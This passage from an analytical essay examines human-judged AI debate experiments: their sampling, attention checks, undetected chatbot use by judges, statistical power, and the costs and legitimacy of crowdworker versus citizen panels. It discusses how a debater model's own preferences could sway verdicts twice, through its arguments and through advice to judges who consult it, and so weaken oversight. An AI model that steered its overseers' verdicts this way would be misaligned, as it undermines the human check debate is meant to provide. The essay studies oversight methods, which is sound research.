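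The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate helped. The final scores were 57.6 per cent for debate and 48.8 per cent for consultancy, a gap of about 9 points. With groups of 92 and 80 people, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 15. The groups may also have differed from the start. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, which suggests that the researchers recruited for each as a separate study, perhaps attracting somewhat different people.

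The researchers recruited about 690 people for the five parts of the experiment and kept 507, though the group sizes in the results add up to only 493. They dropped people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some at random to balance the numbers who began with right and wrong beliefs. They report losses only for the five parts combined, so a reader can't tell whether they dropped more people from debate than from consultancy. If they dropped 27 per cent of the debate group, the average rate, and those people would have guessed at random, the final accuracy of everyone recruited for debate would have been about 55.5 per cent instead of 57.6.

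### Whom the judges can represent

Neither sample is representative of the general public. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are not representative of the United States census, and they deliberately chose sceptics as half of them.

Reweighting the two belief groups shows how much their mix affects the result. Suppose 80 per cent of the public were mainstream and 20 per cent sceptical. Accuracy after debate would hardly change, because mainstream judges scored 71.1 per cent and sceptics 69.0. Accuracy after consultancy would fall from 60.0 to 57.6 per cent, because mainstream judges did much worse there than sceptics. Debate's advantage would therefore rise from 10 to 13 percentage points. But reweighting cannot account for people with mixed views, such as someone who trusts masks and distrusts vaccines, because the researchers screened for clear positions on one side or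 the other.

A researcher who wants to know what careful readers conclude could defend choosing the 51 debate judges, who had shown over several sessions that they engaged with arguments and could explain their decisions. The researcher could not, however, defend treating them as a cross-section of careful readers in general.

Carro and colleagues accepted Prolific workers whose first language was English and who had an approval rating of 95 per cent. They mention no limit on country and no quotas for age, sex or education. Their sample can show that debate helps some English-speaking crowdworkers with unfamiliar facts. It would be hard to say which country's or region's citizens the sample represents, and the researchers don't claim that it represents any.

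### What the safeguards cover

| Safeguard | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing judges beforehand | Survey, then several cuts | Approval rating of 95% |
| Attention | Written replies and reasons | A question about the topic of the debate |
| Speed | Dropped unusually short sessions | Dropped people who finished too fast |
| Manual review | Screening survey | Every submission |
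| Ban on chatbots | None mentioned | Told judges not to consult chatbots, websites or books |
| Test for chatbot use | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Carro and colleagues used a better attention check than an instruction to click "strongly agree". They asked about an uncontroversial aspect of the topic that the debate had covered, so that the question would not hint at the answer. But they asked it after the debate or consultancy, when excluding people who fail can distort the comparison between the two.

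In describing its methods, neither team mentions checking for chatbot use, for example by recording what judges pasted. A ban was a sensible precaution, but evidence suggests that bans reduce how often people admit to using chatbots more than how often they use them. A speed filter probably removes few chatbot users, and manual review would catch only careless ones.

The temptation differed between the experiments because they required different amounts of writing. In the debate sessions run by Carro and colleagues, people only had to choose a statement and rate their confidence. Rahman and colleagues' consultancy interface required at least 50 characters of written feedback in each of three rounds, then an explanation at the end. Their debate interface was much the same, so someone who completed nine debates would have written about 36 responses.

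Choosing judges for "well-articulated reasoning" may also have favoured people who used a model to write. Nobody measured this, but the summarising and drone studies both found that model-written answers covered more than people's own. The final cut could have had only a small effect. If six of the 68 consultancy judges had used a model and all six had been kept, their share would have risen from 9 to 12 per cent. The earlier cuts, from 650 people to 68, could have had a much larger effect, although the screening survey may have required little writing.

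The results contain some indirect evidence about whether judges looked up answers. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, language models without assigned beliefs answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly before any debate, while the human judges averaged 48 per cent. If a tenth of the judges had asked a chatbot and the rest had guessed, the human average would have been about 53 per cent. So it seems unlikely that many judges looked up their first answer, unless the unaided judges did worse than chance. That is possible, because the researchers designed the false statements to be plausible.

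It is harder to be sure that the judges reached their final answers themselves. Several models scored around 90 per cent after reading the debates. If a fifth of the judges had pasted the debate into such a model and the rest had still been guessing, the final score would have been 58 per cent, almost exactly the three debate groups' combined score. Consultancy judges could also have asked a chatbot and did not improve, which counts against this explanation, but 80 people are too few to rule it out.

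Rahman and colleagues also had a language model judge the claims that their human judges had seen. After consultancy, the model without an assigned persona agreed with the human judge 52.2 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Widespread copying from a similar model should have produced more agreement. After debate, they agreed 67.9 per cent of the time. Two judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. Copying could explain the extra 10 points, but so could debates that mislead both people and models. Judges may also have used a quite different model, or used one only to write their explanations, and the agreement rates would not detect either.

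Someone could get a firmer answer by searching the released data for explanations that different judges worded almost identically. That would also be weak evidence, but it would be easy to collect.

### What model-guided judges do to a verdict

On a factual question, judges who consult a good chatbot make debate look more successful than it was. On a contested-value question, they move the verdict towards whatever the chatbot prefers. If c is the proportion of judges who let a model choose for them, h the share of unaided judges who favour one side, and m the share of model-guided judges who favour it, then

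recorded share = (1 − c) × h + c × m

Suppose a quarter of the judges are guided by a model, and 80 per cent of them favour the hip operations, compared with 46 per cent of unaided judges. The recorded share in favour is then 0.75 × 46 + 0.25 × 80 = 54.5 per cent, so the hip operations win even though most unaided judges preferred the drug.

The 80 per cent can arise in two ways that carry very different risks. The chatbot may give each judge a fresh answer and choose the hips four times out of five. The model-guided votes are then separate draws, and the usual formula for chance error applies:

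standard deviation = √(0.545 × 0.455 ÷ 100) = 5.0 percentage points with 100 judges

Alternatively, the chatbot may give everyone who asks the same answer, and the 80 per cent may be the chance that this answer is the hips. The 25 model-guided judges then vote as a block. If the block goes to the hips, their share is about 34.5 + 25 = 59.5 per cent, and if it goes to the drug, their share is about 34.5. The average is still 54.5, but the results fall into two clusters, one on each side of it. The variance now has one part from the 75 people who decide separately and one from the block:

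0.75² × (0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 75) + 0.25² × (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.00186 + 0.01 = 0.01186

The square root is 0.109, so the standard deviation has risen from 5.0 to 10.9 points, and the usual margin of error would be less than half as wide as it should be. Recruiting more judges would hardly help, because the block grows along with the sample. With 1,000 judges, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points, but the true figure is still about 10.1.

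Real chatbot users probably fall somewhere in between, since they use different products and phrase their questions differently. But in a debate they all get the same transcript, so their answers are more likely to be similar than in a survey about their own lives.

A researcher who does not know c can calculate how large it would have to be to change the winner. The unaided judges are evenly split when

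c = (recorded share − 50) ÷ (m − 50)

With a recorded share of 54.5 per cent and m at 80, the tipping point is 4.5 ÷ 30 = 15 per cent. If more than 15 per cent of the judges let a model choose, the unaided majority was on the other side. The best recent estimate of model use for written answers on Prolific is about 9 per cent, and nobody has a good estimate for verdicts, so a recorded share of 54.5 per cent is moderately safe. A recorded share of 52 per cent is not safe, because its tipping point is under 7 per cent, which is below that estimate.

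The researcher can estimate m by giving the transcript to several popular chatbots many times, with each side listed first in half the runs. If the chatbots split about evenly, model-guided judges could shrink a lead but would rarely reverse it. If they nearly all choose the winning side, the result needs a wider margin or better supervision. If they mostly choose the losing side, contamination has probably made the winner's lead look smaller than it was, so the verdict is safer than it appears.

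### When the judge consults the debater's own model

Both experiments used copies of a single model as the two debaters. If some judges also consult that model, its preferences can affect the verdict twice. An earlier experiment by Carro's team found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for a position the model already holds. The model may therefore argue better for its preferred side, and then recommend that side to any judge who asks it for help.

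Suppose that 46 per cent of unaided judges would favour the hip operations after two equally good cases, and that the model's more persuasive case for the operations raises this to 49 per cent. Suppose also that 8 per cent of the judges ask the same model, which tells 95 per cent of them to choose the hip operations. The better arguments alone would give the operations 49 per cent, and the advice alone would give them 49.9 per cent. Both together would give them 0.92 × 49 + 0.08 × 95 = 52.7 per cent, which is a majority, so the health authority would spend £10 million on the model's preferred option while believing it had consulted the public.

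A larger m also makes a result more fragile. Raising m from 80 to 95 lowers the tipping point for a recorded share of 54.5 per cent from 15 to 10 per cent.

Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters. In their experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a related model, and its accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though chance could explain the drop. GPT-5.2, from a different developer, judged the same kind of debate, and its accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. One pair of models isn't enough to establish that the family relationship caused the difference.

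Judges who consult the same model that is debating could damage oversight more than they distort the verdict share. In the hospital debate, the second debater noticed that most of the 40 children were too old to benefit fully from the drug. If neither copy of the model had noticed, a judge who read the trial report herself might have, but a judge who asked a third copy would probably have missed it too. And if developers train debaters on verdicts reached this way, the debaters learn partly to persuade another copy of the same model.

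A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing a debater model that few judges are likely to use. They can also ask judges who admit to using a chatbot which one they used.

### Why 448 sessions carry less information than 448 judges

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 51 people judged 448 debate sessions, an average of 8.8 each. One judge may be unusually good at spotting a weak source, and another may distrust anything that sounds official. These traits affect all of a person's verdicts, so researchers learn less from a judge's ninth verdict than from a new judge's first.

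Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-judge correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two verdicts by one person are no more alike than verdicts by different people, and 1 if knowing one of a person's results reveals all the others. When each judge completes k sessions, the number of independent verdicts that would carry the same information is

effective number = sessions ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With 448 sessions, 8.8 per judge and an assumed within-judge correlation of 0.1, the effective number of sessions is 448 ÷ 1.78, or about 252. This formula applies when every judge did the same number of sessions. If some did many more than others, the effective number is lower.

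| Assumed within-judge correlation | Effective number of verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 448 |
| 0.05 | 322 |
| 0.1 | 252 |
| 0.2 | 175 |
| 1 | 51 |

The consultancy sessions lose a little less information, because those judges averaged only 6.6 sessions each. Assuming the same correlation, the 448 sessions carry as much information as about 287 independent ones.

The 10-point difference between debate and consultancy remains statistically significant after this correction. The difference is about 3.2 times its standard error if all the sessions are treated as independent, and about 2.5 times with a correlation of 0.1. It would lose significance at the usual 5 per cent level only at a correlation of about 0.25. That threshold is probably higher in practice, because the debate judges had all judged consultancies too, so their consistent strengths partly cancel out of the comparison, whereas this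 calculation treats the two sets of judges as different people.

The claim that debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics is less well supported. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also fitted a regression that gave each participant their own baseline, which is the right way to handle people who judge more than once. In that regression, the difference in how much debate helped the two groups could also be due to chance.

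Verdicts on the same claim can also be correlated, because an especially misleading claim will lead most of the people who see it to the wrong verdict. The 448 debate sessions covered at most 121 claims, an average of at least 3.7 sessions per claim. Giving each judge only one session, as Carro and colleagues did, prevents correlation between verdicts from the same judge but not between verdicts on the same claim.

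Repeated judging would probably lose more information on questions of value. A person who believes that saving the young comes first may apply that belief to every health debate, so the correlation between that person's verdicts could be far higher than 0.1. If it were 0.4, ten verdicts from one judge would carry about as much information as two independent ones. The effective number also doesn't measure coverage, because 448 verdicts from 51 people would reflect only 51 sets of values even if the verdicts were completely independent.

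### From factual claims to contested values

Every question in both experiments had a known answer. Carro and colleagues explain that politically divisive topics, where people hold the strongest beliefs, often have no objective answer against which to score a judge. They plan to study such questions separately, with measures such as bias and fairness. Michael and colleagues' instructions for their AI debaters similarly describe a question with "a single correct answer".

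Researchers have long proposed using debate for questions of value. The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists choosing between two immigration policies among debate's possible uses, along with solving equations and choosing a restaurant. But Carro and colleagues cite only one debate experiment on subjective questions, and it used a language model as the judge.

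*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) is the closest test with human judges. It compared debates by AI systems with debates by people, using 120 judges from university debate teams who did not know which were which. They rated how clearly each debate expressed its values and how well it stayed focused on a central value, on scales from 1 to 7. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 6.01 for clarity, slightly above the human debates' 5.77. The human debates scored highest for focus, at 5.91, and judges preferred the human debate in 74 per cent of the direct comparisons of focus that included one.

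Those judges rated the quality of the debates and did not vote on which side was right, so their ratings don't show what share of judges favored each side. University debaters are also trained to follow arguments, unlike most citizens. The finding still matters for the hospital question because an AI debater that clearly mentions each of fairness, suffering, lost years and cost may leave a judge unsure which of these the case depends on. Crowdworkers might then settle on whichever value they noticed first.

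Some measurements from the factual experiments, such as how often an adviser changes people's minds, carry over because they don't need an answer key. When the consultant in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched about 60 per cent of the time. A researcher could measure the same thing for the hips and the drug. The figure would probably differ, since people may give up a guess about a virus more readily than a belief about whose life matters more.

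Another thing to check is how many judges change their answer during a debate. The answer changed in about 26 per cent of the debate sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, and in 25 per cent of those in the main debate group of Carro and colleagues. About three-quarters of the judges therefore kept their initial answer, so an imbalance in the pool would largely remain after a debate.

Suppose that 58 per cent of the crowdworkers and 50 per cent of the public favour the hips before the debate, and that a quarter of the people on each side switch. The crowdworkers' share becomes 0.75 × 58 + 0.25 × 42 = 54 per cent, and the public's stays at 50, so the error from using crowdworkers falls from 8 points to 4. If only a tenth switch, which seems more plausible for firmly held values, the error falls only to 6.4 points, so we can't rely on the debate to correct for a badly chosen pool.

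Gains in accuracy do not carry over to the hospital question. A rise from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent means that judges moved towards the truth, and the hospital question has no correct answer for them to move towards. But it does involve facts, and a researcher can test whether judges know after the debate how many of the 40 children would benefit fully. Both experiments give some reason to expect that debate would improve judges' answers to such factual questions.

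Majority voting in small groups can improve accuracy on factual questions but mislead on questions of value. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority as one verdict. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent afterwards, and to 65.3 per cent when the researchers gave confident judges more weight. But if 46 per cent of judges favour the hips, only 44 per cent of random groups of three will favour them. Grouping exaggerates the majority's lead, which helps when the majority is right but distorts estimates of how opinion divides. Weighting by confidence would also give extra votes to people who are sure of their values, which seems hard to justify.

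The researchers also let some judges discuss the debate in a chat room, usually in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This should make a health authority wary of adding a short online discussion and calling it deliberation. The result provides little evidence about citizens' assemblies, whose members have days to talk, hear from experts and can ask for missing facts.

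Neither experiment collected enough verdicts on any single question to estimate what share of people would decide each way. Rahman and colleagues collected about four debate verdicts per claim, and Carro and colleagues spread the 92 people in their main debate group across up to 100 subtopics. Averaging over many questions is a good way to test a debate method, but the health authority would need several hundred people to judge the same question.

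## Choosing a judge pool, with costs and a combined design

The health authority could recruit judges by opening a study to anyone on Prolific, filling quotas there, buying places on a probability-based online panel (whose members a survey company first invited at random), or drawing residents by lottery. Prices vary widely, and the most expensive pool isn't the best for every purpose.

### What a judge costs

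Rahman and colleagues paid $1,480 to the 650 people who took their screening survey and $493.33 in fees to Prolific, for a total of $1,973.33, or about $3 per survey. The survey took a median of 9.5 minutes. Only 51 of the 650 went on to judge debates, so finding each judge cost nearly $39. Judges averaged 8.8 debates each, which would have cost about $34 per judge at the survey's rate of about $16 an hour plus the same one-third fee. A study that needs judges with unusual beliefs can therefore spend more on finding them than on their judging.

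Carro and colleagues paid averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across the five parts of their experiment. They adjusted the pay as they learned how long the tasks took, and also to encourage people to arrive on time for group sessions. A one-third fee would raise the range to about £14 to £26. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507, so if they paid everyone they dropped, each usable hour would have cost between £19 and £36 with the fee included.

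Probability-based panels cost far more, because the company has to recruit people who weren't looking for surveys. RAND, an American research institute, charges $20,750 for a ten-minute survey of 500 adults and $37,000 for 1,000. It lists no prices for longer adult surveys, but going from five minutes to ten adds $9,375 for 500 people. If each further five minutes added the same, a twenty-minute debate with 500 judges would cost $39,500.

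Lottery panels cost the most. According to Climate Assembly UK's *Budget*, the House of Commons gave the assembly £120,000, and two foundations first promised £200,000 each. The foundations later raised this to £220,000 each because of Covid-19, which brought the total to £560,000, or £5,185 for each of the 108 members.

The assembly's report describes its timetable but doesn't give total hours. The three weekends in Birmingham ran from Friday evening to Sunday lunchtime, and the three online weekends had three short sessions each. If each Birmingham weekend took 12 hours and each online weekend took 6, the total was 54 hours per member, at a cost of £96 an hour. The cost would be £130 an hour if the total were 40 hours, and £74 if it were 70.

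Ireland has spent more per member. Its assembly on gender equality had 99 members and cost over €1.5 million, according to Kildare Nationalist's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. The first Irish assembly cost more than €2 million over two years, and the government had set aside €1.906 million for it in 2017 alone, according to Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2017). It considered five topics, at about €400,000 each. An authority with several hard decisions to make could save money by using the same panel for all of them.

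| Pool | Basis | Cost per judge | Cost per judge-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Prolific sample | 20 minutes at $16 an hour, plus a one-third fee | $7.11 | $21 |
| Quota-matched Prolific sample | The same, plus any charge for ready-made quotas | $7.11 or more | $21 or more |
| Probability-based panel | RAND, 500 adults, 10 minutes | $41.50 | $249 |
| Probability-based panel | RAND, 500 adults, 20 minutes (extrapolated) | $79 | $237 |
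| Climate Assembly UK | 108 members, about 54 hours each | £5,185 | £96 |
| Irish assembly on gender equality | 99 members, assuming 54 hours each | Over €15,000 | About €280 |

Climate Assembly UK cost less per member-hour than RAND's panel at any recent exchange rate, because each member took part for so many hours. The assembly paid members £150 a weekend, which comes to £900 each over six weekends, or about £17 an hour. That is within the range that Carro's team paid crowdworkers. These payments made up only about 17 per cent of the budget. The rest had to cover costs such as travel, hotels and a professional facilitator at every table.

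At £96 per person per hour, the 40 residents in the hospital example would cost about £92,000 for their two weekends, roughly the price of nine hip replacements. The actual cost would probably be higher, because preparing speakers and briefings costs about as much for 40 people as for 108.

### Which pool suits which purpose

| Pool | Comparing debate with consultancy | Estimating the public's verdict | Deciding in the public's name |
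|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform sample | Good | Poor | No claim |
| Quota-matched sample | Good, and allows checks by group | Usable when the margin is wide | No claim |
| Probability-based panel | Good but expensive | Best of the four | Weak claim |
| Citizens chosen by lottery | Too few people | Poor, especially after deliberation | Strongest claim |

A researcher comparing two debate procedures mainly needs a large number of judges. If judges are right 60 per cent of the time after debate and 50 per cent after consultancy, an experiment needs about 385 judges in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Hiring 770 judges for twenty minutes each would cost about $5,500 on Prolific and roughly $58,000 on RAND's panel. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable in either pool, so most researchers would do better to spend the difference on repeating the experiment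 with other topics. Two groups of 20 citizens would be almost useless here, because chance alone could produce a gap of 31 points.

Quotas are still worth having in such an experiment, because they guarantee enough people without degrees for a separate result.

For an estimate of the public's verdict, bias matters more than the number of judges. Suppose the crowd leans 6 points towards the hips and a probability-based panel leans 3, roughly in line with the average errors Pew found. With 500 judges, chance adds a standard error of 2.2 points. Together, bias and chance give a typical error of √(6² + 2.2²) = 6.4 points for the crowd and √(3² + 2.2²) = 3.7 for the panel. If the authority spent the panel's $39,500 on Prolific, it could hire more than 5,500 crowdworkers, but their typical error would still be 6.0 points.

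Some panels also reach people whom Prolific can't. Ipsos invites random addresses to join its American KnowledgePanel and gives internet access and a tablet to those who need them, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Omnibus* (2024). That would include some of the older people most likely to need a hip replacement. Panel members still read alone at home, so the authority would need the same checks for skimming and chatbot use.

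A cheaper option is to ask a probability sample the hospital question without any debate. Survey companies run omnibus surveys, in which several clients share one questionnaire and pay by the question. Three simple questions would cost $3,000 at Ipsos's 2024 prices, $6,000 at RAND's and $8,250 at the prices in NORC's *AmeriSpeak Voter Surveys*. If 50 per cent of the omnibus sample favoured the hips and 58 per cent of the crowdworkers did before reading the debate, the authority would know that support among its crowdworkers started about 8 points too high, but not how the public would have responded to the arguments. An omnibus doesn't suit the debate itself, since RAND prices complex questions separately, according to its *Omnibus Surveys FAQ*. These panels are all American, so a British authority would need quotes from British ones.

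### Whether legitimacy needs a lottery

Political theorists disagree about whether a lottery gives a panel the right to decide in the public's name.

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore argues that elections favour people who stand out, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance to take part in government. Peter Stone, in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), values lotteries because they keep all reasons, including bad ones, out of the selection. An official who wanted a panel full of hip patients couldn't arrange one through a fair draw. On Prolific, by contrast, participants choose the study themselves.

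Low acceptance weakens the argument from equal chances, since only the chance of receiving a letter is equal. In *Against Elections* (2014), Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing elected legislatures with randomly chosen ones. He would keep service voluntary but pay well and fit it around work and family. These terms might persuade a shift worker to serve, but not someone with no interest in the subject.

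Another argument is that a lottery panel can give decision-makers a public mandate. James Fishkin, in *When the People Speak* (2009), argues that a random sample that has learned about an issue and deliberated shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. Lorraine Whitmarsh, an expert who helped design Climate Assembly UK, said its report gave policymakers "a clear mandate" for bold action. Net Zero Watch, which campaigns against net-zero policies, replied that the findings were neither a mandate nor a reflection of public opinion. The group is partisan, but it is at least partly right that the findings don't reflect public opinion, because deliberation is meant to change members' views and the public hasn't deliberated.

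Cristina Lafont develops a stronger version of this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), arguing that people outside the panel are being asked to defer blindly. Suppose the 40 residents vote 22 to 18 for the hips. A mother who wasn't on the panel can't tell whether two weekends of study would have put her among the 22 or the 18, so she has no reason to adopt the majority's view just because the members resemble her. Lafont thinks such panels are useful for prompting public debate but shouldn't replace it. The objection is convincing against a binding vote, but much weaker if the authority publishes the panel's reasons and gives the mother time to answer them.

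Theorists also dispute whether panel members can be accountable. Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), object that voters can't remove people they never elected, and that ruling by lottery would take away the equal power a vote gives everyone. Guerrero replies that elections hold politicians to account only if voters know what the politicians are doing, which they often don't. He adds that lobbyists find it harder to buy influence over people who don't have to campaign. Even if he is right about elections, a resident who serves for two weekends isn't accountable to anyone. The simplest remedy is for the panel to advise and the authority to decide, so that the authority remains responsible for the £10 million.

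The organisers' influence is harder to remove. At Climate Assembly UK, four Expert Leads helped draft the structure and themes, wrote a brief for each speaking slot and suggested speakers. Parliament had the final say over the plans. Members sometimes voted on options that others had prepared. As a precaution, the organisers sent every part of the plans to a 19-member advisory panel that included people from Greenpeace, the Adam Smith Institute, business groups and trade unions, and they put the talks online. Afterwards, 78 per cent of members agreed that the information had been fair and balanced, 6 per cent disagreed and 16 per cent were unsure. This is reassuring, but members couldn't easily notice arguments that nobody had presented.

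An AI debate with crowdworkers has the same weakness. Someone still has to write the question, choose the options and decide what evidence the debaters can use. If the authority never mentions a third use for the £10 million, neither crowdworkers nor citizens can choose it, though citizens who meet in person can at least ask why it is missing.

The people who weren't chosen never agreed to the arrangement. Landemore suggests that the public could authorise it as a whole, for instance in a referendum. Ireland went further in 2018, when every voter had a say on an abortion reform that followed the first assembly's recommendations. A regional health authority can't hold a referendum on every drug, but it can announce beforehand what the panel is for and promise to respond in public. The promise matters because national climate assemblies seem to have had little influence on policy so far, according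 to CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025).

On balance, a lottery isn't enough to make a decision legitimate, and it isn't always necessary. An accountable authority can decide for itself and treat crowdworkers' verdicts as one piece of evidence. But it can't honestly tell the parents that the public made the decision when 500 paid volunteers from a website made it.

### Correcting a crowd with a small citizen panel

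A researcher who needs many debates judged can combine a large crowd of crowdworkers with a small group of citizens. Suppose a national health body runs 200 debates, each between a treatment that helps many patients a little (side A) and one that helps a few patients a lot. Crowdworkers judge all 200 debates, and citizens chosen by lottery judge 20 that the researcher picks at random.

The crowd gives side A 54 per cent on average over the 200 debates. On the 20 that both groups judge, the citizens' share for side A is 6 points lower on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of 10 points from one debate to the next. The researcher subtracts the average gap from the crowd's overall share:

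corrected share = 54 − 6 = 48 per cent

margin of error = 1.96 × 10 ÷ √20 = 4.4 points

The corrected share therefore lies between about 43.6 and 52.4 per cent. The correction removes the crowd's majority for side A, but the citizens could still favour either side. Two refinements to the margin nearly cancel out. With 20 debates, the multiplier should be 2.09 instead of 1.96, which widens the margin to 4.7 points. The sample is a tenth of the 200 debates, which narrows it again to 4.4. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the citizens would have to judge about 65 debates.

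The crowd's verdicts improve the estimate only if the two groups tend to agree about which debates side A wins easily. Suppose the citizens' share for side A has a standard deviation of 20 points across debates. Using only the citizens' 20 results would give a margin of 1.96 × 20 ÷ √20 = 8.8 points, twice as wide. If the crowd's shares vary just as much, a gap with a standard deviation of 10 points implies a correlation of 0.875 between the two groups. At a correlation of 0.5, the crowd's verdicts add no precision, and below that the corrected estimate is less precise than the citizens' results alone.

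The combined design saves less money than one might expect. With 50 crowdworkers per debate, each working twenty minutes at £16.93 an hour plus a one-third fee, the crowd costs about £75,000. Forty citizens judging 20 debates at £96 an hour each add about £26,000. For the same total of £101,000, the citizens could judge nearly 80 debates without the crowd, and the resulting estimate would be slightly more precise. The combined design makes sense mainly when the researcher needs crowd verdicts on every debate, for example to train a model that predicts them, or when citizens don't have 26 hours each to read.

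#### What the margin leaves out

The margin of 4.4 points omits the largest source of error if the same 40 citizens judge all 20 debates. These citizens may favour side A slightly more or less than other citizens would. That lean affects every gap equally, so the standard deviation of 10 doesn't capture it. If the correlation between one citizen's verdicts on different debates is 0.4, the shared lean has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.25 ÷ 40) = 5 points. Combining this with the 2.2 points from the choice of debates gives √(5² + 2.2²) = 5.5, which raises the margin to about 10.7 points. Using different citizens for each debate would shrink the shared lean but require recruiting many more people.

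The correction also moves the crowd's result towards that of the citizens who accepted the invitation, and they differ from the public. If they discuss the debates or question experts before voting, the 6-point gap reflects both who they are and what they learned. The researcher can separate the two effects by having the citizens read the same transcripts as the crowd and vote privately before any discussion, then vote again afterwards.

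A correction for the average is unreliable for any one debate. If the crowd gives side A 54 per cent in a debate that the citizens didn't judge, the corrected figure is again 48 per cent, but with a margin of error of about 20 points. An authority that cares about a single decision, such as the one about the £10 million, should therefore have the citizens judge that debate directly.

The correction fails altogether in some circumstances:

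- The researcher picks the 20 most interesting debates instead of a random 20, and the crowd's bias is different in those.
- The crowd changes between the 20 debates and the other 180, perhaps because a new chatbot becomes popular or the platform admits a wave of new members.
- The researcher applies the 6 points to a new kind of debate, such as one about prisons, where the crowd may lean the other way.
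- Side A stands for different values in different debates, so its average share means nothing.

A gap that varies by topic is easier to handle. Suppose the citizens are 12 points lower in debates about children and no different in the rest, and half the debates are about children. The average correction of 6 points is then right overall but off by 6 points for each kind of debate. The researcher can draw ten debates at random from each kind and correct each kind separately, though this widens the margins of error.

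### What to report

Survey companies already publish much of what readers of a debate study need. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *APPC Vaccine Recommendations Omnibus Methodology Report* (2026) gives the dates of a probability-based survey of 1,031 people, how many answered online (1,001) and by telephone (30), and a cumulative response rate. A cumulative rate is much more informative than the survey completion rate alone because it counts losses at every stage. If 10 per cent of the people invited join a panel, 60 per cent of them stay and 50 per cent of those complete the survey, the cumulative rate is 3 per cent.

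A debate study should report:

- Recruitment: how many people were eligible or invited, and how many started, finished and stayed in the analysis. For a lottery panel, state whether the count is of letters or people.
- Quotas: which traits the researcher balanced, the target and the number achieved for each, and any weights.
- Exclusions: how many judges each rule removed, separately for debate and consultancy and for groups such as graduates and non-graduates, and whether the rule came before or after the judges were assigned.
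- Experience: how many studies the judges had completed, whether they had rated chatbot answers or judged the same question before, and how many debates each one judged.
- Model use: what the researcher told judges about chatbots, what the study recorded, how many judges each check flagged and how many admitted using one.
- Results with and without suspect judges: the verdict share and number of judges for everyone, then again without those who failed the attention checks and without those suspected of using a model.
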